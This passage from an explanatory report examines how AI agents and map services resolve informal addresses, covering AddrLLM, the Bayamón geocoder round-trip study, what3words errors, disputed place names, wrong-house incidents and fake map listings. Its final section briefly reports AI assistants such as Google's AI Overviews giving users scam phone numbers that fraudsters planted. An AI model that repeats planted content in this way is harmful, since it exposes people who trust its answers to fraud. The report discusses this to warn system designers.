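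For the hardest addresses, JD doesn't know the correct standard form, so it has no right answer to train on, but it does know where the courier delivered the parcel. Yang and colleagues had the model attempt to rewrite such addresses, using 4 million pairs of customer text and delivery point, and scored each attempt:

score = 0.2 × similarity to the customer's text + 0.2 × similarity to the address a reverse geocoder gives for the delivery point + 0.6 × closeness to the delivery point

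Closeness is 1 if JD's geocoder places the rewritten address within 100 metres of the delivery point. It falls with distance and is 0 at one kilometre or more. The first term discourages the model from dropping details, for example by shortening "Outlets Store (Eastern door)" to "Outlets Store". The model also receives ten stored addresses that a search tool estimates are nearby, so JD can add new addresses without retraining it.

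In a test where a tenth of the addresses had sent parcels to the wrong place, AddrLLM corrected 43.9% of those addresses. Without training on delivery points from couriers' records, it corrected 21.8%. It left 99.9% of the good addresses correct. During 60 days of live use in Zhejiang province, it rewrote an average of 754 addresses a day and corrected more than 40% of them.

JD runs AddrLLM only on addresses that another program has flagged, to save computing power, but this also prevents errors. The Zhejiang system handles around 2 million parcels a day. If AddrLLM rewrote every address and spoiled 0.1% of the good ones, it would cause about 2,000 errors a day while fixing about 300. An agent that rewrites every address before using it could also cause more errors than it fixes.

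In these figures, an address counts as correct if it leads to the right delivery station, because couriers there use the written text to find the door. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent could find a particular house. Yang and colleagues also don't separate alias errors from other errors. An agent that uses a rewritten address should still pass on the customer's own words.

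Delivery points also contain errors, since a courier may mark a parcel as delivered while driving. *GenHAR* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used motion sensors in couriers' handheld devices to tell whether a courier was walking, climbing stairs or standing still. If the courier was driving throughout the few minutes around a delivery report, the software could discard the report's coordinates. With data from JD couriers, the system inferred the locations of over 6.8 million addresses.

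Hong and colleagues checked 1,000 of these against known locations, and 93.3% were within 100 metres, with a margin of error of less than two percentage points. If the sample is typical, about 450,000 of the 6.8 million locations are more than 100 metres off. Even a location within 100 metres may not identify a house, because that distance is about the radius of the search circle drawn earlier for the parcel.

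### Names that people collect

People can also compile local names directly. *SentinelAI* (Ho and Zaslavsky, 2026) describes a system that turns emergency reports into standard records for US 911 centres. Its geocoding agent first looks up a caller's words in a curated collection of local landmarks, businesses and everyday place names. If that isn't enough, it queries a service such as Google Maps or OpenStreetMap and chooses among the results using the type of incident, the responding jurisdiction and other known details. It stores the coordinates with the caller's description and a measure of confidence.

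Searching the local collection first would help with the fig tree only if somebody has entered the tree there. The agent would then find it before it gets to the café result. Otherwise, the search would move on to the map services and return the same café as before.

Ho and Zaslavsky did not measure the geocoding agent's accuracy. Their one worked example is a flood in San Diego County on January 1, 2026. The places in it are Central San Diego County and the San Diego River, which can both be located without a collection of nicknames. The example also doesn't show how often the agent's high-confidence answers are right, which a dispatcher would want to know before relying on them.

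In Puerto Rico, Padilla worked with a community organisation to make homes without formal addresses reachable. They started with a FEMA dataset that records buildings whether or not they have a street name. The organisation's members visited neighbourhoods and linked residents' phone numbers and email addresses to their buildings. An organiser could then select an area on a map and message or survey everyone in it.

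Padilla proposes the term "Reliable Places" for places that earn trust by repeatedly supporting successful contact and services, and intends their record as evidence for assigning a formal address later. A home could then receive services before any office has named its street. Padilla's *Wrong yet Confident* shows the need for this, since three geocoders all failed to return a street address for 10% of the locations tested. But Reliable Places is so far only a concept, with no accuracy figures and no rule for how many successes are enough.

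Confirmation from the recipient is better evidence of a successful delivery than a courier's report. If a stranger accepts the parcel at the café, the courier's system still records a delivery, and a few more such deliveries would make the café look like a reliable location for the uncle.

### Who decides what a place is called

Residents in the Puerto Rican project often wanted to name streets after respected neighbours, historical events or natural features. Padilla argues that officials should reconcile these names with their own requirements, because a name they impose may lack legitimacy and may not last. Map companies' labels can cause a similar problem because they can spread faster than a government's.

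In spring 2018 Google Maps relabelled Rincon Hill and two other San Francisco neighbourhoods as "East Cut". The Conversation's *What if Google tried to rename your neighborhood?* reports that Uber and other businesses picked up the name while residents objected. A local benefit district, a nonprofit funded by a tax on property owners, had already approved the name in 2017. Its director, Andrew Robinson, told ABC7 News, in *Rebranding brings new name for San Francisco neighborhood*, that the city does not get involved in naming neighbourhoods and that names come from the community, though this one came from the district's board.

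Hoodline's *'The East Cut' Vanishes From Google and Apple San Francisco Maps* (2024) reports that the "East Cut" label had disappeared from Google Maps by September 2024, and credits Reddit users with noticing. It also mentions a survey, organised by a long-time resident, in which 90% of residents disapproved of the name. An agent should still keep "East Cut" as an alias, because people can dislike a name and type it into a delivery app anyway.

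Other labels have weaker local support. FlowingData's *when bad data leads to a disappearing neighborhood* (2019), drawing on Caitlin Dewey's reporting, describes how Google Maps called the Fruit Belt in Buffalo, New York, "Medical Park" from the late 2000s, though its 2,300 residents did not. In Los Angeles, "Silver Lake Heights" disappeared from Google Maps a few days after an LAist reporter asked Google about it. Readers then found the name on a federal map from the 1920s, so a label that residents don't recognize may once have been in use.

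Residents also disagree about local names. The Conversation cites research in Philadelphia by the sociologist Jackelyn Hwang, who found that minority residents tended to call a wide area "South Philly", while white residents divided it into neighbourhoods with names such as "Graduate Hospital" and "G-Ho". No single list of names and boundaries would fit both groups. An agent is more likely to pick the right area if it can identify the speaker or has access to their earlier addresses.

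Official names can also change suddenly. In August 2026 President Trump ordered Lake Ontario renamed "Lake America", and the US government updated its list of place names to match. Google's *How the GNIS Lake Ontario/Lake America name change in the U.S.* (2026) explains that the company follows official sources. Its maps show the new name to users in the US, the old one to users in Canada, and both to everyone else. Apple Maps still showed Lake Ontario on August 30, as Axios reported in *Google Maps switches to "Lake America"* (2026). By September 2 Apple had also switched for US users, according to OPB's *Apple changes Lake Ontario name to 'Lake America' for US users* (2026).

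Some Ontario government websites displayed "Lake America" without anyone there choosing it, because they take their map data from Google. *Google Maps changes Lake Ontario to 'Lake America' in US* (Crellin, 2026) lists the provincial liquor retailer's site among them. An agent could make the same mistake if it runs on a server in the US and writes to a customer in Toronto.

An agent can understand an instruction without deciding which name for a place is correct. It can store every name as an alias, with a note of who uses it and when. It has to choose only when it writes a name itself, and the choice should depend on who will read it. A courier's form needs the name the courier's software accepts, and a message to a person should use the name that person uses. Records of use can't settle which name is truly local, because apps suggest names as people type. If an app suggests "East Cut" and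 customers accept it, it will appear in the records as a name they use.

### Codes in place of names

Location codes identify places without using names. They divide the ground into small squares and give each square a code, even on roads without a name. A phone can calculate the code from its coordinates, and another phone can turn the code back into a location.

- Plus Codes, from Google, use letters and digits, as in 7JWVF23W+GQQ. Longer codes stand for smaller squares, so nearby places share their first characters. Every code in Delhi starts with 7JW.
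- What3words gives each square of about 3 by 3 metres a combination of three words.
- DIGIPIN, from India Post, gives each 4-by-4-metre square in India a code, which has ten characters according to Drishti IAS, a company that coaches candidates for civil service exams.

India Post argues for DIGIPIN because Indian addresses have long depended on local memory and on landmarks such as a temple or a banyan tree. A code also helps an agent because it needs no interpretation. If the uncle sent the right code for his gate, the agent wouldn't need the fig tree to find it.

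Somebody still has to produce the right code, which Rustogi and colleagues found is difficult. In a sample of 500,000 phone locations at Delhivery, only half had a reported accuracy of 50 metres or better, and only 10% had one of 5 metres or better. When the company asked customers to mark their home on a map instead, only 25% put the pin within 100 metres of where its staff later recorded the home. The person ordering may also be away from the delivery address, as in the parcel example. A code for a square a few metres wide can therefore identify the wrong place.

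Rustogi and colleagues also object that codes are hard to remember and that most give no hint of where a place is. For example, two neighbours can have completely different three-word addresses. They favour a rival scheme based on street names, but their objections are still valid.

What3Words codes are also easy to confuse. Arthur (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of the What3Words Geocoding Algorithm*, simulated what happens when someone mistypes a letter or mishears a word, such as "clause" for "claws". The company's terms prohibit using its word list, so he generated a million random triples from about 43,000 common English words instead. Such errors could turn about two-thirds of the triples into another valid address. About a quarter had more than three possible confusions, but the app suggests only three corrections.

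What3words replies that similar addresses are mostly so far apart that the mistake is obvious. This is a fair defence against some errors. Rustogi and colleagues' example of a small slip moves the location from Alaska to India, and an agent would catch it by checking the code against the town in the instruction. That check fails when the two places are close together. Arthur calculated the chance that a circle of radius r metres contains at least one confusable pair, if the company had assigned its addresses at random:

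P ≈ 1 − exp(−c × a² ÷ 2T), where a = π(r ÷ 3)²

Here a is the number of squares in the circle, c is the average number of confusions per address, and T is the number of possible addresses. With c = 3 and all 40,000 words available everywhere, the chance that the circle contains a confusable pair of addresses reaches about 50% at a radius of 4 kilometres. But the system uses only a subset of its words in any one area, so the chance reaches 50% at a radius of about 500 metres. Arthur argues that the real risk is higher because the system does not scatter its words randomly enough. The chance that a particular house belongs to a confusable pair is far smaller. Even so, Mountain Rescue England and Wales advises people to use what3words only together with another way of giving their location.

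A written address is less vulnerable to mistakes than a code. If the customer misspells "fig", the black gate and the name of the town still help, whereas one wrong word in a code can lead to another valid place. It therefore makes sense to send both the address and the code. India plans to combine them in a similar way. A Government of India policy document (2025) describes digital addresses as a support for traditional ones, and people would attach their own labels and descriptions to a DIGIPIN. A draft law published by India Post would let registered companies issue address identifiers and authorised agencies validate the information behind them, which again raises the question of who has authority over an address.

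### Where learning from use fails

Rarely visited places leave too few records. Swiggy's method needs at least 10 addresses in a group, and Ganesan and colleagues say that it covers a place poorly when few people there are customers. A house at the end of a mountain road may never qualify. Repeated success takes time to build up as well. A standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that the next delivery will succeed after n successes and no failures at

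(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

One success gives 67%, five give 86%, and 18 give 95%. A household that receives one parcel a month would take a year and a half to reach 95%. The rule assumes no other knowledge of the place, so a resident's confirmation could shorten the wait considerably.

A different error occurs when a landmark moves. If a bakery moves across town, years of old delivery records still place "behind the bakery" at its former site, and for some time they outnumber the new ones. Giving recent records more weight helps with the bakery, but it also makes the system lose landmarks like the fig tree, which fewer people mention each year. AddrLLM's store of addresses is easy to update, but somebody still has to notice that an entry is out of date. Systems that learn from customers can also learn false names that someone has planted.

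The people who supply the data give up some privacy. JD's Suzhou records average about 600 positions per person, and the method uses all of them, including those at work or at a friend's home. He and colleagues say that users authorised the collection, but people who let a shopping app see their location may not expect it to reveal what their neighbours call a building. Swiggy's method needs only one anonymised position for each saved address. GenHAR detected 2.15 billion activities by 9,985 couriers in a month, or about 215,000 per courier. This data can support fairer pay for couriers who climb many stairs, but it also gives the employer a detailed record of their day.

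Padilla's system links a phone number to a building, so owners who built without a permit have reason to ask who else can see that link. India's plan at least leaves the choice to the resident. The official release quoted in The Week's *Postal Dept releases policy document on Digital Address DPI* (2025) promises people "meaningful control over their address data".

Privacy and coverage conflict. Requiring a name to come from at least 10 households makes it harder to trace to one family, but excludes the isolated homes that most need a learned address. For the parcel, the best record would be an earlier delivery to the uncle. The courier company may well have one, but the agent can't use it through a booking form that accepts only a street address or a pin. If the company let any agent look up a delivery point by name or phone number, anyone could find out where the uncle lives.

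## Map answers that are wrong but marked certain

Delivery records can also show how often a map service is wrong, because the recorded points don't depend on a map. In *Wrong yet Confident*, Padilla used such points to test three geocoders in Bayamón, a Puerto Rican municipality that mixes urbanization addresses with kilometre markers. The study is mainly about silent failure, in which software returns a wrong result with no sign of error.

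### From a door to an address and back

The points come from a federal food programme that delivered house to house during the pandemic in 2020. Its records cover 32,019 deliveries at 24,501 different points. No household received more than one delivery, but neighbours in the same building often share a point, and some people collected their food at the vehicle. Padilla kept one copy of each point, because a geocoder gives the same answer for the same point every time and a block of flats would otherwise count many times.

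In 2025 Padilla ran the points through Google, HERE and Nominatim. Each test followed the same steps:

1. Take a point c where a delivery succeeded.
2. Send c to the service and get an address (reverse geocoding).
3. Send that address back to the same service and get a new point, c′ (forward geocoding).
4. Measure the distance between c and c′.

That distance is the round-trip offset:

offset = d(c, c′), where c′ = forward(reverse(c))

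Padilla measures d over the Earth's surface with the haversine formula:

d = 2R × arcsin √( sin²(Δφ ÷ 2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ ÷ 2) )

Here R is the Earth's radius (about 6,371 kilometres), φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the two points, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude.

A correct address should lead back to roughly the starting point. Software testers call this kind of check metamorphic testing. When they have no list of right answers, they check a relation that right answers would have to satisfy. Padilla used this method to screen thousands of addresses without looking each one up. Padilla treats an offset of up to 50 metres as accurate and one of more than 2 kilometres as a silent failure.

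### What the services returned

The services often failed at the reverse step. The table shows what they returned, as a share of all 24,501 points.

| Result of the reverse step | Google (%) | HERE (%) | Nominatim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full address | 54.0 | 80.5 | 76.4 |
| Road only | 19.9 | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| Unresolved | 26.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Only the full addresses went on to the forward step, so the percentages in the next table are shares of each service's own full addresses (13,221 for Google, 19,727 for HERE and 18,719 for Nominatim).

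| Round-trip offset | Google | HERE | Nominatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 49.2 m | 13.6 m | 12.2 m |
| Mean | 554.7 m | 67.3 m | 22.4 m |
| Largest | 56.1 km | 107.0 km | 2.3 km |
| Under 50 m | 50.6% | 91.2% | 95.3% |
| 50 to 200 m | 29.1% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 200 to 500 m | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 500 m to 2 km | 6.9% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Over 2 km | 10.0% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

Google's mean is about 11 times its median because a minority of its addresses led a long way off.

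Nominatim did well partly because it had good, recent data for Puerto Rico. Volunteers traced the island's roads and buildings for OpenStreetMap after Hurricane María. Padilla therefore doesn't see the result as a reason to switch to Nominatim in general.

In the study, none of the three services found a full address for 2,441 points, or 10.0% of all the points. Google found 13,221 addresses, but 1,322 of them (10.0% of Google's addresses and 5.4% of all the points) led to a place more than 2 kilometres away. An agent would know about the 2,441 failures because it would receive no full address, but it would have no warning of the 1,322 wrong locations.

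The figure of 2,441 is slightly too low. Padilla calculated it before reclassifying 692 of HERE's results as less than a full address, and calls it a lower bound. The study's separate figures for urban and rural areas imply at least 2,600 points without an address. The true share is probably between 10.6% and 12.8%.

Comparing map services reveals only some of their errors. For 26% of the points, HERE and Nominatim both found an address and Google did not. All three found an address for 46%, though not necessarily the same one. When Padilla checked a small sample by hand, Google had in several cases returned the wrong street while Nominatim had returned the right urbanization address, yet both results counted as full addresses.

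### Eight kinds of fault

Padilla sorts the failures into eight kinds, and the main one in urban areas is "paradigm mismatch". Google looks for house numbers that run in order along a street, as on the US mainland, but many Puerto Rican urbanizations identify a house by a lot code. For one registered property, Google returned a number on the wrong street, 87 metres away. HERE returned the right lot, offset by 22 metres, and Nominatim returned the right street.

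Google also put the wrong municipality into 20 addresses ("municipality contamination"). The forward step then found a real place in another town, up to 56 kilometres from the delivery.

In 10 cases, HERE returned a business, landmark or public building instead of a home ("POI substitution", where POI means point of interest). Padilla describes the substitutes as nearby places, but the largest offset was 107 kilometres. Perhaps the reverse step returned something close to the home, and the forward step then found another place with a similar name. That would be the same error as sending the uncle's parcel to the café.

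HERE sometimes placed a whole group of rural homes where their private road meets the highway ("entrance collapse"). Four delivery points within 113 metres of each other all got the address kilometre 12.4 on highway PR-167, and their median offset was 5.1 kilometres. Another 11 points shared kilometre 5.4 on PR-830, with a median offset of 1.1 kilometres.

All three services had trouble with homes set back from the road ("property centroid displacement"). The address is correct, but its official position is on the highway and the house is somewhere inside the property. This happened at 584 points, about 38% of which were off by 100 to 200 metres and 20% by one to two kilometres. This error is hard to separate from entrance collapse, since HERE's cases also come from kilometre markers.

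Nominatim had two faults of its own. The first, "address hallucination", occurred where its map data was thin. It sometimes combined parts of a neighbour's address into a plausible address for the wrong lot, usually less than 100 metres away. The second, "territorial status miscoding", affects programmers who limit a search to Puerto Rico. PR looks like the right country code, but Nominatim lists the island under US. All 18,719 forward searches failed with PR, while 99.8% succeeded with US.

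The last kind, "complete invisibility", covers the points for which no service had an address. Padilla found two of them in the government's property register, so a place can have a legal record and still be missing from all three services.

According to Padilla, better software could fix four of these kinds: paradigm mismatch, wrong municipalities, substituted businesses and borrowed addresses. The other four need better addresses. This division is not clear-cut. A programmer can fix the country code by changing two letters, as Padilla acknowledges. A house behind a highway entrance may not need a new address either, if the courier company saves the location of its last delivery there for the next driver.

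The eight kinds also leave most of Google's large errors unexplained. Of the 1,322 addresses that were off by more than 2 kilometres, only 20 were off by more than 10 kilometres, and those are the ones with the wrong municipality. None of the other faults Padilla describes for Google produces an offset above 2 kilometres. Google's overall mean implies that the remaining 1,302 were off by about 2.3 to 4.9 kilometres on average, which would often still be inside Bayamón. One possible cause is a missing urbanization name, which can leave several houses with the same address. Padilla doesn't test this, but an agent working in Puerto Rico should check that the returned address still includes the urbanization name.

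### Urban and rural areas

Padilla classed 8,904 of the points as urban and 13,569 as rural, and left 2,028 unclassified. The services did much worse in the countryside.

| | Urban (%) | Rural (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google found a full address | 66.0 | 46.2 |
| HERE found a full address | 94.1 | 71.9 |
| Nominatim found a full address | 93.3 | 67.8 |
| None of the three did | 1.4 | 18.4 |

In urban Bayamón, an agent that got no address from Google could usually get one from HERE. A second service also helps in the countryside, but nearly one home in five there has no full address in any of the three services. A fourth might find a few more, but for most of these homes the agent will need a saved delivery point or directions from someone who knows the road.

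The table also overstates the rural results, because it counts an address as found even if the coordinates lead to a highway entrance. From there, a courier with the resident's directions can continue up the track, but one with only the coordinates may reasonably conclude that there is no house.

### When no result is safer

For an agent, a wrong address is usually worse than no result. But people often compare geocoders by the share of queries that return something, which counts a wrong address as a success and an empty result as a failure. Padilla gives two examples from rural properties. For one, Google returned nothing, so a system would have to look for help. For the other, HERE returned an address 1,222 metres from the delivery point and gave it its strongest precision label. Padilla then describes an autonomous system that sends a vehicle to the highway entrance, records a success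 and leaves the household with nothing.

The vehicle is an illustration. The study's data comes only from successful deliveries, so it can't show how often a wrong address causes a failed one. The reasoning still applies to the parcel. If the search for the old fig tree found nothing, the agent would have to try something else, such as messaging the uncle, but when the search returns the café, the agent can book the van straight away.

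An empty result is safe only if somebody deals with it. A government form that rejects an address it can't find prevents aid from going to the wrong house, but the family still gets no aid. In an emergency, even a short delay can do harm. The advantage of "no result" is that the agent can still choose what to do next.

### What a precision label means

Google labels the precision of each match as ROOFTOP (the most precise), RANGE_INTERPOLATED, GEOMETRIC_CENTER or APPROXIMATE. HERE's most precise label is houseNumber. In Bayamón, all 30 results with an offset above 10 kilometres carried the most precise label their service offers.

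Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. A precision label can't be calibrated because it isn't a probability. This causes problems when a programmer treats the label as a probability, for example by letting an agent send a vehicle whenever the label is ROOFTOP.

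Padilla reports that only 50.6% of Google's ROOFTOP results were within 50 metres, but gives the same figure for all of Google's full addresses and has no breakdown by label. Either the 50.6% doesn't describe ROOFTOP results specifically, or nearly all the addresses were marked ROOFTOP, in which case the label could hardly help an agent tell good results from bad ones. We therefore don't know whether ROOFTOP results were more accurate than the rest.

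A ROOFTOP label can also be accurate when the round trip fails. If the reverse step returns the address of a house 87 metres away, the forward step may then find that house's roof exactly. The label describes how precisely the service located the address it received, even though that address was already wrong. The 50.6% therefore doesn't measure how often Google finds the right roof when a resident types a correct address. That rate could be much higher, or it could be lower if residents write addresses in a form that Google handles badly.

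A company with its own delivery records can work out what a label is worth. It would take addresses as customers wrote them, run the forward step alone, and group the results by label and type of area. In each group it would then calculate

share correct = results within r metres of the delivery point ÷ all results in the group

where r depends on the task. A courier who can look around might need 50 metres, and a drone much less. With 400 addresses in a group, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points. The share for urban addresses shouldn't be applied to rural ones, given how far apart they are in Bayamón.

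### Weaknesses of the round trip

The method needs a known starting point, and an agent with only a phrase doesn't have one. The agent could try the reverse by searching for "old fig tree", turning the result into an address and searching for that address. It would start and end at the café, with an offset close to zero, which shows only that the service is consistent about where the café is. The round trip is useful for testing a service in a town before an agent relies on it, or for checking addresses in a courier's existing records.

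A service can also be consistently wrong. If its database has the wrong address for a house, the reverse step returns that address and the forward step leads back to the same house. The offset is zero, even though nobody who lives there uses the address. A neighbour's address can also pass the check. If houses stand 12 metres apart, one four doors away is still within the 50-metre limit. Padilla says the round trip alone can't catch the addresses Nominatim took from neighbouring houses, and suggests comparing them with the property register.

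An address can be correct even when the offset is large. The homes set back from the highway have correct addresses, and a letter or a courier with directions may reach them without trouble.

Padilla emphasises that the round trip detected all 30 errors above 10 kilometres, while the share of queries answered detected none. But the study identifies those errors by their round-trip offset, so the method was bound to find them. A fair test would need wrong addresses found in another way. The manual check comes closest. Padilla examined 58 cases using street-level photographs, maps, local knowledge and, in part, the property register. Padilla chose them to cover different situations, so they confirm that the faults are real but can't show how many the round trip misses.

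The study also claims a clean gap between right and wrong results, so that any limit between 50 metres and 2 kilometres would separate them. This is roughly true of HERE and Nominatim, which have 8.3% and 4.6% of their addresses in that range, but not of Google, which has 39.4%. A limit of 50 metres would accept about 6,700 of Google's addresses, and a limit of 2 kilometres about 11,900. Padilla says elsewhere in the study that results in this range need further checks before a system acts on them, which fits the data better. Anyone using the method on Google has to choose the limit according to what the courier or vehicle can do on arrival.

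The delivery records all come from one round of deliveries, and 99% come from one municipality. Homes that the drivers never found are missing, which probably makes Bayamón look easier than it is. Padilla has not released the points, because they could reveal which households received food aid. The published code comes with 500 invented points, so other researchers can run the method but can't recalculate the results. Padilla tested only Google's standard geocoder. The address validation service that Google sells separately has special handling for urbanization names and might have done better.

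The study is still good evidence that a major map service can return hundreds of wrong answers marked certain in one place. Its percentages shouldn't be applied to other places without a local test.

### Why the best service depends on the place

Google came last of the three services in Bayamón, but when Gaere and von Wangenheim tested twelve geocoders on untidy addresses, mostly from North America and Europe, Google came first and Nominatim last. The table shows both sets of results. The Bayamón columns, calculated from Padilla's figures, give the share of all 24,501 points for which the service found an address that mapped back to within the stated distance of the point.

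| Geocoder | Untidy web addresses: right map cell (%) | Bayamón: within 500 m (%) | Bayamón: within 50 m (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 88.3 | 45 | 27 |
| HERE | 85.1 | 78 | 73 |
| Nominatim | 55.6 | 76 | 73 |

The reversal is partly due to location. Google's software handles mainland street numbers better than lot codes, and Nominatim had the volunteers' maps. But the two tests also used different kinds of input. The web addresses were in people's own words, and Nominatim often returned nothing because of one word it couldn't match. This never happened in Bayamón, because each service received an address it had just produced itself. Nominatim may do much worse than its results in the table if an agent sends it a Bayamón resident's own wording.

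A developer can't choose a map service for an agent from a general ranking. HERE looks like a safe choice in both tests, but there were only two, and neither used addresses based on landmarks. It would be better to try several services on a few hundred local addresses with known locations, written the way local people write them. If that isn't possible, the agent can query two services and compare the coordinates. Padilla advises investigating a disagreement rather than averaging the coordinates, since the midpoint between a right answer and a wrong one is usually wrong too.

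### The wrong house in Atlanta

People have acted on wrong locations with serious results. Before dawn on October 18, 2017, an FBI team broke down the door of Curtrina Martin's home in Atlanta, set off a flash-bang grenade and pointed guns at her. Her seven-year-old son was in the house. According to *Federal Tort Claims Act* (2025), a Harvard Law Review article on the resulting court case, the lead agent, Lawrence Guerra, had warrants for 3741 Landau Lane and had surveyed that address a few days earlier. Hours before the raid he set out to check it again, but his personal GPS device directed him to 3756 Denville Trace, Martin's house. He then used the same device to lead the team there.

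The agents apparently didn't notice the street sign or the number on the mailbox. They realised their mistake when one of them found mail inside with the address on it. *Atlanta family's landmark case against FBI revived by federal judges* (Manins, 2026) reports that the two homes look different and are separated by three houses and a cross street. Guerra later threw the GPS device away and has not explained why.

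The address on the warrants was right. The GPS device may have failed, but nobody can now test it. Guerra's check failed because he repeated the drive with the same device, which would repeat any error it had made. The number on the mailbox would have been a real check because it didn't come from the GPS. An agent makes the same mistake as Guerra if it confirms a geocoder's answer by sending the query to the same geocoder again.

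In June 2025, the US Supreme Court allowed the family's lawsuit, *Martin v. United States*, to continue, but left open whether a legal exception for officials' discretionary decisions protects the government from such claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025). On October 7, 2026, an appeals court ruled that the exception does protect the government, ABC News (2026) reported. The same judges said that the family can sue Guerra, because a jury could find that he had "failed to engage in reasonable efforts to avoid error". The family's lawyer plans to ask the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling on the government.

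### The wrong house in Texas

In March 2016 a demolition crew in Rowlett, Texas, was supposed to tear down a duplex at 7601 Cousteau Drive but instead tore down the one at 7601 Calypso Drive, a block away. A tornado had damaged the Calypso Drive duplex in December, and its owners were waiting to have it repaired.

The crew called their supervisor first, as Lindsay Diaz, one of the owners, describes in The Independent's *Workers demolish wrong house after relying on Google Maps for directions* (2016). They confirmed the house number, the corner lot and the tornado damage, but nobody confirmed the street. All three details also fitted the Calypso house, so the call made everyone more confident without ruling out the wrong building.

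Fox 26 Houston's *Demolition firm blames Google Maps glitch for tearing down the wrong house* reports that an employee texted an owner images in which Google's arrow for 7601 Cousteau pointed at 7601 Calypso. The images show the map error, but the employee sent them after the demolition, so they don't prove that the crew had followed the map. The sign at the corner of the two streets was also twisted at the time, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Demolition company bulldozes wrong house in Rowlett*.

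The address was correct, so both the map and the crew's check failed. A second map would probably have helped, because Gizmodo noted that Apple Maps didn't seem to have the error. 9to5Google reported that Google later corrected its own map. The round trip might not have helped if it started from the Calypso house, because Google's reverse step could have returned 7601 Cousteau, and the forward step would then have led back to the same house. If it started from the real 7601 Cousteau, it would probably have shown an offset of about a block.

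### The wrong flat in Nanjing

This kind of mistake can also happen without a map. *邻居家装修却把我家拆了* (任, 2026) reports on a court case in Nanjing, China, in which a resident hired a firm to renovate flat 2802. The resident gave the right number, but the workers wrote down 1802. They went to that flat, entered the door code and began removing walls, cabinets and floors. The code worked because the developer had set the same initial code for every new flat on the estate, and the owner of 1802 had not moved in or changed it.

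The property management company discovered the error when it came to clear the rubble and the flat number didn't match. The court ordered the renovation firm to pay 57,280.72 yuan, including 21,000 for the time the flat stood empty. It found that the resident who had ordered the work wasn't at fault, because they had given the correct number.

Here the address was right, but the workers copied it wrongly. They may also have taken the open door as a sign that they were in the right place, although the code would have opened any flat that still used it. An agent can misread a successful booking in the same way. The courier's form will accept any valid address, including the café's, so a successful booking is not evidence of where the uncle lives.

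People made the decisions in Atlanta, Rowlett and Nanjing, so these cases can't show how often an AI agent would make such a mistake, but they do show that starting with a correct address is not enough. An agent should keep the original wording through every step and compare it with the final booking before anyone or anything is sent, using a detail that would differ at the wrong house.

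## Planted names, pins and listings

The map errors in Bayamón and Rowlett were apparently honest mistakes, but people also put false entries on maps deliberately, usually for money. Informal addresses are easy to exploit because the landmarks they refer to often have no genuine entry on the map. If somebody adds a fake city hall, the real one is still there, with an official record and many websites that mention it. The fig tree has no such record, so whoever first adds an "Old Fig Tree" to the map determines where software will find it, as the café's owner has already done by accident.

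A thief would gain little by planting a false map pin for a tree to steal one parcel. A planted name or pin is more useful to a thief when many people are looking for the same place, so the informal names most at risk are probably those a whole town uses, such as the name for a clinic or for the place that hands out aid after a storm.

### Fake businesses on Google Maps

The most detailed study of fake listings, *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (Huang, Grundman and colleagues), dates from 2017. It examined more than 100,000 business listings that appeared on Google Maps between June 2014 and September 2015 and that Google suspended for abuse. Google supplied the data and employed some of the researchers.

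Google checked new listings by mailing a card with a code to the listed address. Some scammers rented mailboxes to receive the cards. A quarter of the fake US listings that Google had checked by mail shared an address with at least nine others.

About 40% of the fake listings were for tradespeople who visit their customers, especially locksmiths. A typical fake locksmith showed a local address and phone number, quoted a low price, and demanded more once the job was done. Another 13% were for restaurants, hotels and similar businesses. In these cases, scammers usually took over a real business's listing and linked it to their own booking site, which charged a commission. Customers mostly still reached the business they wanted. An agent that checked only the name and the pin would have found nothing wrong with these listings.

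The table shows how common fake listings were in the United States.

| Type of business | Fake listings on an average day (%) | Views that went to fake listings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Locksmiths | 42.7 | 11.1 |
| Other contractors | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Restaurants and other food | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Hotels | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All types | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Local rates varied widely around the average. In West Harrison, a small community in New York State, 83.3% of search results for locksmiths were fake, compared with 15.6% in New York City. West Harrison was the worst case in the study, but the contrast fits the idea that false entries are most successful where there are few genuine ones.

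One loophole came from a feature meant to help with difficult addresses. If Google's software couldn't interpret an address but the postcard still arrived, the owner could set the pin by hand. Scammers used this to move listings across the country. One locksmith confirmed an address in White Plains, New York, then appeared on the map in Yadkinville, North Carolina. UC San Diego's *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* reports that Google later required more evidence for implausibly long moves and began to ignore deliberately garbled text in addresses. But people with informal addresses need a way to set a pin by hand, and their addresses can look garbled too.

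The 0.5% in the last row is probably too low. Blumenthals (2017), a blog about local search, objected that the figure counts only the listings Google caught. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate how many Google missed, because a street photograph may be out of date and can't confirm a suite number.

Google's more recent posts also don't estimate how many fake business profiles remain. Google's *New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* reports that the company removed or blocked more than 12 million of them in 2024, and Samantaray (2026), in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*, reports that it removed more than 13 million in 2025. Blocked edits rose from 70 million to 79 million over the same period. These increases could mean more fraud or better detection. Google's *We're taking legal action to stop fake review scams* announced a lawsuit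 against someone the company accused of posting more than 350 fraudulent profiles and over 14,000 fake reviews to support them.

### Altered names and pins

Volunteer-edited maps such as OpenStreetMap don't require postcard verification, so a false entry is easier to add. *Defacing the map* (2014) describes vandalism and advertising on these maps. Some of it is obvious, such as links to pornography in the details of a popular building. Other cases are harder to detect because the place is real and only its description is misleading, as when someone labels a nightclub a tourist attraction. One OpenStreetMap contributor systematically deleted shop names because he didn't want the project to become commercial. Deletions also matter to an agent because, when the right place is missing, the second-best match moves to the top of the search results.

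Samantaray explains that Google now emails business owners about important edits to their profiles before the edits go live. This protects places whose owners have claimed their profile, but the corner where the fig tree stood has no owner to notify.

### False phone numbers in AI answers

Since 2025, several reports have described AI assistants giving out phone numbers that scammers had planted. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, describes people who lost money after calling fake support lines shown in Google's AI summaries.

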